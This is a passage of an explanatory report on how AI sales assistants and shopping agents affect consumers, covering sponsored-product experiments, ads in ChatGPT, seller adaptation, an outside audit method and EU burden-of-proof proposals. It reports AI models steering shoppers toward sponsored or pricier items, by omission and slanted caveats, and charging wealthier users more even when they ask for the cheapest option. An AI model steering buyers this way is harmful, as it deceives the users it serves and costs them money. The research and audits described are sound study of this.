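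Simulated customers can't show how much any of this harms real ones. GPT-4o mini never receives the watch case, so it can't discover that the material is wrong, return the case or avoid the seller in future. The characters also had to buy something, so the experiment can't show whether better pitches raise total sales or only shift sales between sellers. Even when simulated customers are free to buy nothing, language models reproduce that choice poorly, according to research cited in Huang and Xiao's *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026). El and Zou note that real people can check facts elsewhere and penalize sellers who make them up, which might reduce the deception.

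### Steering real shoppers

In early 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495 (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026). The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chat assistant running on one of five leading models. After choosing, people could keep the book or take $1 instead. They faced the same choice between book and cash again after learning which books were sponsored.

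| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Change in share keeping the book, after learning about the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | −1 point |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | −3 points |
| Chat that promotes sponsored books | 61.2% | −5 points |
| Same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | −5 points |
| Chat that promotes sponsored books subtly | 40.7% | −5 points |

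About 20% of people would choose a sponsored book by chance. Switching from search to chat made little difference, but instructing the assistant to promote sponsored books led at least a third of shoppers to choose a different book. Only 22% of the people who used that version without labels noticed any bias. Adding labels and a warning had a small effect that could be due to chance, which is discouraging for rules that rely on disclosure.

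The assistants rarely made up facts. They wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about others, and added caveats to the others. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant played down the alternatives more. An assessor who only checked facts would miss most of the steering.

It is less clear whether shoppers lost by it. At first, between 30% and 39% kept their book, with no significant difference between the versions. Perhaps the sponsored books suited people about as well as the ones they would have chosen. But people decided before reading the book, so anyone the assistant had misled would still have overvalued it. The offer also doesn't show whether a book was worth $2 or $7 to someone. Some who later changed their minds may have been correcting a mistake, while others may just have resented the manipulation.

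The harm is easier to measure when a sponsored product costs more and is otherwise the same. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle conflicts between a company's interests and a user's. Most models favored the company in many of the situations tested. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much. If the products are equally good, a buyer who follows that advice loses the whole price difference.

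### Ads inside ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put ads in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) describes a test in which the marketing-software company SE Ranking entered 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States. About a quarter of the prompts produced an ad, and roughly one ad in seven was for the wrong topic. Google's AI Mode shows ads about as often as ChatGPT does, according to *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026).

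Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) explain in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* that ads appear on the free and low-cost versions of ChatGPT. With another colleague, they created 91 simulated accounts to see who gets ads. Accounts with lower-income profiles were more likely to see them, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

Counting ads does not show whether they change ChatGPT's recommendations. OpenAI says they don't, and that advertisers can't see users' chats. On its Japanese page about the ads, *ChatGPT での広告のテスト* (2026), the company also reports no effect on its measures of consumer trust. But participants in Salvi and colleagues' study mostly failed to notice much stronger steering, so stable trust is weak evidence that users are no worse off. Because OpenAI has introduced ads country by country, researchers can record answers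 to the same shopping questions before and after the ads arrive.

A labeled ad can change a model's answer if the model reads it. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a controlled test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labeled drug ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that it does not allow ads near health topics. A company could also avoid this effect by adding ads only after the model has written its answer.

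### Four studies of shopping agents

A shopping agent that earns nothing from sellers can still choose badly, and sellers can adapt to it. Four papers from 2026 study these problems. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues tested real models in *Et Tu, Brute?*. Affonso simulated whole markets in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, as did Huang and Xiao in a separate paper. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* is purely theoretical.

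| Study | Method | Measure of buyers' gains | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priyanshu and colleagues | Tests of 13 real models with invented users | Average price of recommended items, not surplus | Eight models recommended more expensive options to richer users |
| Affonso | Simulation in which a formula replaces the agent | Quality minus price | Surplus falls by 37% when the platform and sellers both exploit the agent's biases |
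| Huang and Xiao | Simulation in which language models play renters, assistants and sellers | Renters' spending | Renters with an assistant save $13.70 a day if sellers don't adapt and $8.70 if they do |
| *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* | Theory | True value minus price | Surplus can rise or fall, depending on the type of AI and the products on the platform |

Priyanshu and colleagues gave agents access to a user's profile and emails and a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or PhD programs. The 32 invented users covered every combination of five traits, such as wealth and health, and made identical requests. With Claude Opus 4.8, the recommended flights cost $198 more on average for wealthy users than for poor ones. This could be a matching gain, since richer travelers may be glad to pay for a better seat.

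That defense is much weaker when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. For someone who really wanted the cheapest flight, the extra $208 is a loss. The gap was only about $20 each for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Either setting a maximum price or hiding the user's financial information nearly removed the gap for most of the capable models, but hiding other traits sometimes widened it. No airline caused this effect, and in an airline's accounts it would look like ordinary demand for better seats.

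### When sellers adapt to agents

Affonso simulates six sellers whose products differ in quality and price. The shopping agent's choice depends partly on quality and price, but much more on a product's position in the list, badges such as "Top Pick" and the wording of the description. Affonso based the size of these biases on earlier research, including a test in which real agents chose from the top half of a list 77% of the time. The platform learns by trial and error how to rank products. Sellers learn how much to bid for a better position and how aggressively to word their descriptions.

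If only the platform learns, consumer surplus falls by 27%, because the platform starts to rank products by sellers' bids. If only the sellers learn, surplus rises by 9.6%, because sellers of better products earn more per sale and can invest more in their descriptions. These effects add up to a fall of about 17%, but when both learn, surplus falls by 37%. Affonso points out that antitrust law focuses on coordination between competitors and would miss this harm, since a platform and its sellers do not compete and never need to communicate.

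These percentages depend on an agent that can barely tell good products from bad ones. The buyer's surplus is 0.30 when the platform ranks by quality and 0.19 when both sides exploit the agent. By the paper's formula, the same agent without biases would choose almost at random and get its buyer only about 0.14, although the best product offers 0.41. The biases help buyers when the best product is at the top, because they lead the agent to it. The result that the platform's ranking matters is therefore more credible than the 37% figure.

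Huang and Xiao simulated a car rental market with 200 renters and six companies to study how sellers change their prices. Half the renters received an assistant. The contracts included a preselected add-on of up to $12, which an assistant could cancel online, and a refueling charge of up to $15, which only the renter could avoid.

Companies responded by cutting these fees and raising the daily rate by $4.40. Renters with an assistant still saved $8.70, of which $5.00 came from lower bills. The other $3.70 came from completed bookings, because simulated renters without help often failed to book a car and had to spend $120 on taxis.

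People without an assistant face the higher daily rate and are more likely to pay the remaining fees, but in the full simulation they spent only 38 cents more a day, with a margin of error of 94 cents. A simpler model had predicted $3.60 more. The increase was smaller partly because a company that drops a fee drops it for everyone. The result also depended on which language model played the companies, since some models were much less likely to drop fees than others.

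The dollar amounts may not apply to real renters. Simulated renters read the fine print on more than 80% of days, whereas at most 1% of real online shoppers read it. Spending also leaves out the time people take to refuel. Huang and Xiao cite a randomized test in a real marketplace, in which a tool that showed shoppers the full price eliminated most of the overcharge from fees revealed late. That test measured the benefit to the tool's users, not how a whole market of sellers would respond.

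### How a good shortlist can make a buyer worse off

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* distinguishes an assistant that recommends two products from an agent that picks one. In its model, three firms sell products of high, middle and low quality. The platform hosts two of the products, but the AI has access to all three and to each consumer's preferences. People who compare products themselves give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out more.

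Suppose a shopper values the three products at $100, $75 and $20. Without AI, the shopper sees the high-quality product at $60 and the low-quality one at $15. The high-quality product costs four times as much but is worth five times as much, so quality stands out. The shopper buys the high-quality product and gains $40. With the assistant, that product falls to $55 and appears next to the middle one at $38. It costs 45% more than the middle product but is worth only 33% more, so price stands out. If the shopper switches to the middle product, the gain is only $37, when the high-quality product would have given $45. An assessor should therefore check what people buy as well as whether the assistant ranks products correctly.

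An agent that picks the product itself avoids this mistake, but it can let firms charge more because it gives full weight to quality differences that a distracted shopper would partly ignore. In the model, an assistant can benefit both consumers and the platform if the platform hosts the high- and middle-quality products, and an agent can do so if the platform hosts the high- and low-quality ones. A platform that uses AI generally profits most by combining an agent with the high- and middle-quality products. This combination can leave both the platform and consumers worse off than the platform's best option without AI.

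### An audit that outsiders can run

An outside assessor can test a sales assistant or a shopping agent by posing as a buyer with known needs. The assessor writes the buyer's profile in advance and uses a demand model or a survey of real buyers to put a dollar value on each feature. Suppose a student values a basic printer at $120 and wireless printing at another $20, but has no use for a scanner. The store sells three printers.

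| Printer | Value to the student | Price | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wireless | $140 | $90 | $50 |
| B: wireless, with scanner | $140 | $115 | $25 |
| C: basic | $120 | $100 | $20 |

For each conversation, the assessor calculates:

shortfall = surplus from the best available item − surplus from the recommended item

The shortfall from recommending B is therefore $25. A simpler profile could describe a shopper who wants the cheapest wireless printer, and the shortfall would then be the difference in price.

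The assessor also compares every factual claim with the manufacturer's specifications and marks it as true, false or unsupported. Another language model can do a first pass, but people should check everything it flags and a random sample of the rest. When only 2 or 3% of pitches are deceptive, even a few marking errors can distort the result. The assessor should also record whether the assistant mentioned the best item and how much it wrote about each item, because an assistant can steer a buyer by leaving things out, without making any false claim.

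The assessor then repeats the conversations with a different commission. The results might look like this:

| Per 100 conversations | Equal commissions | Higher commission on B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended A | 80 | 45 |
| Recommended B | 10 | 50 |
| Recommended C | 10 | 5 |
| Contained a false or unsupported claim | 4 | 5 |
| Average shortfall | $5.50 | $14.00 |

The $5.50 shortfall with equal commissions comes from ordinary errors, and the higher commission adds $8.50. False claims hardly increase, so checking only the assistant's factual claims would miss this harm. Buyers may still be better off with the assistant than without it. If the student would fall short by $20 on average when using the store's ordinary search page, the biased assistant's $14 shortfall is still an improvement.

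Outsiders usually can't set commissions, but a cooperating seller could turn its sponsorship on and off in randomly chosen weeks. Researchers could also build a similar assistant on the same model and assign sponsorship at random, as Salvi and colleagues did. That second approach would show what the model does when told to promote products, but not what instructions a real company gives it.

Language models answer the same question differently each time, so the assessor needs many conversations. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in how often an assistant recommends B takes about 700 conversations at each commission level. For a shopping agent, the assessor can also shuffle the products to test for position bias, and change the user's apparent wealth while keeping the request the same.

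Invented buyers can't show how many real people would follow the advice, but the assessor can find out by giving real shoppers the same choice and recording what they buy. If 60% follow the recommendation and the rest ignore it, the higher commission on B costs the average shopper about $5.

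## A complete assessment worked through with numbers

This example uses an invented marketplace whose AI optimizer ranks products, writes marketing messages and adjusts some prices. Results from a year-long holdout, scaled up to all customers, put yearly revenue at $1,100 million with the optimizer and $1,000 million without it. Revenue here means everything buyers pay, including the part that goes to independent sellers.

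Purchases that would have happened anyway now cost 1% more, which accounts for $10 million of the gain. New purchases account for the other $90 million. Costs have not changed, so the $10 million is price extraction and buyers lose all of it. For the new purchases, assume that:

- each dollar of informed purchases yields $0.30 of consumer surplus, beyond what the buyer would have gained by spending it elsewhere
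- each dollar of mistaken purchases loses $0.50, measured from informed valuation

If *m* is the share of new spending that is mistaken, then in millions of dollars:

change in consumer surplus = −10 + 90 × (0.30 × (1 − m) − 0.50 × m) = 17 − 72m

This is zero when m is 0.236, so consumers gain if less than about 24% of the new spending is mistaken. The company has never tested for mistakes, but suppose studies of similar companies suggest that m is between 10% and 35%. Consumers could then gain as much as $9.8 million or lose as much as $8.2 million, and the assessor can't tell which. The midpoint of the range for m gives a gain of $0.8 million, but reporting a small gain would be misleading, because the evidence is about as consistent with a loss.

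Total surplus is easier to judge. If each dollar of new purchases costs 60 cents to supply, the marketplace and its sellers gain $46 million ($10 million from higher prices and $36 million from new sales). Total surplus changes by 63 − 72m, which is positive for every plausible m. Part of that $46 million may have come from rivals, and the assessor would have to subtract their lost profits.

### What to measure next

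A sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time to see how much the result changes. In this table, the other inputs stay at their central values, with m at 22.5%.

| Input | Plausible range | Change in consumer surplus, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue gain | $80 million to $120 million | −1.6 to +3.2 |
| Price increase on existing purchases | 0.8% to 1.2% | +3.0 to −1.4 |
| Loss per dollar of mistaken purchases | $0.30 to $0.70 | +4.9 to −3.3 |
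| Surplus per dollar of informed purchases | $0.20 to $0.40 | −6.2 to +7.8 |
| Share of new spending that is mistaken (m) | 10% to 35% | +9.8 to −8.2 |

Measuring m would help most, while a more precise estimate of the revenue gain would barely help. Suppose the company corrects the main mistakes for a random half of shoppers, with and without the optimizer, and finds that m is between 12% and 18%. Consumers then gain between $4.0 million and $8.4 million, as long as informed purchases yield about $0.30 per dollar. If they yield only $0.20 and m is 18%, consumers lose $3.3 million, so the assessor should check the demand estimate next. With the gain of $0.50 and loss of $0.60 per dollar used in the earlier three-optimizer example, consumers would gain at every m up to 35%.

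How an optimizer produces new sales also helps in estimating m. In *Steering Fallible Consumers*, Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi (2023) compare steering people toward products they truly value with steering them toward products they overestimate. In their model, steering toward overestimated products makes people buy more without improving what they choose, so strong steering of this kind mostly adds purchases they would otherwise have refused. This harms them unless they had been refusing things worth having. Heidhues and colleagues argue, from suggestive evidence, that companies often steer on the basis of shoppers' mistakes when they use experiments to decide how to market a given product. They think steering is more likely to help when it relies on a shopper's own search within a narrow category. The assessor should therefore estimate m separately for sales from search and from marketing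 messages.

### Better fit on existing purchases

So far the calculation assumes that the optimizer changed only the price of existing purchases. But a better ranking may also lead people to a more suitable item at the same price, which adds nothing to revenue. Let *b* be the extra value per dollar of existing purchases:

change in consumer surplus = 17 − 72m + 1,000b

Existing purchases total 11 times as much as new ones, so even a tiny b matters. An improvement of one cent per dollar adds $10 million, which turns the worst result above into a gain of $1.8 million. If the ranking steers people to items worth one cent less per dollar, the best result becomes a loss of $0.2 million. If b could be anywhere from −1 to +2 cents, the uncertainty in b changes the result by up to $30 million, compared with $18 million for m, so the assessor should measure b first.

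One way is to offer swaps to frequent customers, who would probably have bought something anyway. A few weeks after a $50 purchase, the company offers some of them a free exchange for the item the old ranking would have recommended, plus a random amount of cash. It offers customers in the holdout the reverse exchange. Suppose the first group needs $1.50 on average to swap and the second needs $0.50. People dislike swapping in either direction, so the optimizer's advantage is half the difference, or 50 cents, which is one cent per dollar spent. Waiting a few weeks lets people learn what the item they bought is worth to them, although they still have to judge the other from its description.

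### What a short experiment misses

Sellers may respond to the optimizer by raising prices for everyone, as in the Expedia simulations. A 1% rise across the marketplace would not show up in the holdout comparison, but it would cost buyers about $11 million, more than the largest gain in the original range.

Teh and Wright (2022), in *Intermediation and Steering*, model an intermediary that recommends sellers partly for the commissions they offer. Steering raises both commissions and prices, and prices rise further when more sellers compete, whereas competition usually lowers them. In the model by Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi, the price response depends on the kind of steering. An intermediary that knows how much people truly value a product still charges well below that value, because they might mistakenly refuse a higher price. One that knows their mistakes charges people who overestimate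 the product for the overestimate as well. Price responses are therefore most worrying when m is high.

Buyers' learning has the opposite effect. Suppose m starts at 35% and half of the remaining mistaken spending disappears each year, while everything else stays the same. Consumers lose $8.2 million in the first year and $0.3 million in the second, then gain $3.6 million in the third and $5.6 million in the fourth. After four years they are slightly ahead, although a one-year experiment would have shown only the first-year loss.

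Learning may not last, however. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, point out that new customers keep arriving, people forget, and companies find new ways to hide costs. They also suggest detecting learning by checking whether people who have just paid a fee are less likely than others to pay it next time. Those people should be less likely to pay if they hadn't known about the fee, and more likely if they value the service. The marketplace could make the same comparison for purchases it suspects are mistakes, and it should keep its holdout for several years.

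### When competition returns the profit

Competition can also return some of the extra profit to buyers. Suppose rival marketplaces adopt similar optimizers and then cut their delivery fees to win customers. The holdout doesn't measure this benefit either, because both groups pay the same delivery fee. If competition returns 18% of the $46 million, buyers break even when m is 35%. But the buyers who gain from lower fees may not be the ones who made the mistakes.

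Gabaix and Laibson explain this with a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. The hotel also charges $20 for extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost it nothing to provide. Careless guests ignore the extras when they book. Careful guests avoid them, at a cost of $10 in inconvenience, for example by taking taxis instead of renting a car. If 60% of guests are careless, the extras bring in an average of $12 per guest, so strong competition pushes the price of a room down to $88.

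| | Room | Extras or inconvenience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any guest at a hotel with free extras | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Careless guest at a hotel with hidden charges | $88 | $20 | $108 |
| Careful guest at a hotel with hidden charges | $88 | $10 | $98 |

Careless guests subsidize careful ones. The hotels earn no extra profit, but guests are $4 worse off on average, because careful guests go to trouble to avoid extras that cost nothing to provide.

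An honest competitor doesn't necessarily end this, though some economists had expected it to. If the honest hotel, whose extras are free, warns people about its rival's hidden charges, a guest who understands the warning will prefer to pay the rival $88 and avoid the extras. The honest hotel pays for the warning and gains none of its rival's customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". It disappears when fewer than half of guests are careless. If 40% are careless, the rival's room costs $92 and a careful guest's total is $102, so the honest hotel wins that guest at $100.

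*Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) shows that hidden charges go back to buyers only if the advertised price can fall far enough. Sometimes it can't, either because the discount would attract unprofitable customers or because the law prevents it. A credit card company that pays people to sign up will attract many who never use the card, and US law restricts discounts on mutual funds.

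Suppose five companies sell a product that costs $30 to supply and has an unavoidable hidden fee of $20. If the advertised price could fall to $10, competition would return the whole fee to buyers. If it can't go below $25, buyers pay $45 and the companies earn $15 per sale. A company that reveals the fees can win every buyer, but it can then charge no more than the product is worth.

If the product is worth $40, a company that reveals the fees earns up to $10 for each buyer in the market. Hiding them earns it $3, a fifth of $15, so some company will reveal them. If the product is worth only $28, less than it costs to supply, revealing the fees earns nothing, so every company keeps hiding them, however many competitors there are. Careful buyers don't help careless ones in the model, because they choose a better product if one exists while careless buyers keep paying for the bad one.

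An assessor should therefore not assume that competition has undone the harm. If the invented marketplace already delivers for free, it can't cut its delivery fee. Heidhues and colleagues suggest looking for surprisingly high profits in a market with many competitors. They also cite two studies of a 2009 US credit card law that suggest limits on some fees did not raise other charges. Companies in that market do not seem to have been returning all their fee income through lower prices.

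### How to word the verdict

The wording should become more definite only as the evidence improves. For the invented marketplace, it might develop like this:

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The company's revenue figure | "The company reports $100 million in extra revenue. The effect on consumers is unknown." |
| A holdout with prices and quantities, and estimates of surplus per dollar | "Existing purchases cost $10 million more. Consumers gained overall only if less than about 24% of new spending was mistaken." |
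| The same, plus studies of mistakes at other companies | "The effect on consumers was between a $9.8 million gain and an $8.2 million loss." |
| The same, plus the company's own test of mistakes | "Consumers probably gained $4 million to $8 million in the first year, if sellers' prices and the fit of existing purchases did not change." |
| The same, plus measurements of fit and a long comparison of regions, all showing a gain | "Consumers gained compared with the previous system, including after sellers responded." |

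For each verdict, the assessor should also state the counterfactual and the period covered. "We found no harm" is misleading if the study could not have detected an $8 million loss, so the assessor should state the smallest loss the study could have detected. Words like "manipulated" imply intent, which measurements of surplus can't establish.

### Who should have to prove what

When m could be anywhere from 10% to 35%, neither side can prove its case, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If critics have to prove harm, the optimizer stays as it is, but if the company has to prove that consumers benefit, it must change the optimizer or produce better evidence.

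The main argument for placing the burden of proof on the company is that only the company can run the decisive test. The test, correcting mistakes for 1% of shoppers for a year, would cost at most about $0.3 million of the revenue the optimizer added. If critics bear the burden, a company that suspects m is high also has a good reason not to measure it.

European consumer groups and researchers have made similar proposals. BEUC, a European consumer organization, asks in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that businesses prove they comply with the law once consumers point to possible misconduct. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform regulation, argues that a trader should have to explain any sign of an unfair practice and disclose the relevant evidence. ECC-Net, a consumer-advice network, wants companies that sell subscriptions to keep records showing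 that customers knowingly agreed.

Business groups disagree. Svenskt Näringsliv (2025), the Swedish employers' confederation, urges caution about reversing the burden of proof. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok argued in a public consultation that existing law already addresses the harms. There are also good practical objections: no company can prove that none of its sales rest on mistakes, small companies have too few customers for precise tests, and disclosure can expose trade secrets. Gabaix and Laibson also warn that the costs of regulating hidden charges could easily exceed the benefits.

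An industry letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2026) says the European Commission's scrutiny board found the evidence for new rules not robust enough. The board's opinion dates from 2024 and concerned an earlier review of consumer law. The Commission has since published an impact assessment, which estimates that its new proposals could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including lost time (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*).

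While preparing those proposals, the European Commission asked for views on reversing the burden of proof where consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty getting information, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes. The Commission published its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on November 11, and the European Parliament and national governments have yet to take positions. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would ban harmful personalized pricing based on profiling only where the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, and usually only the trader's own records show what it knew.

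Sharing the burden of proof would answer most of the objections. Critics would first have to point to a warning sign visible to outsiders, such as unexplained price differences or advice that changes with the seller's commission. A large company would then have to produce its holdout results and test for the mistake in question. If it refused, the regulator could assume the unfavorable end of the plausible range, which here is a loss of $8.2 million. A company that believed its m was closer to 10% would have a good reason to run the test.
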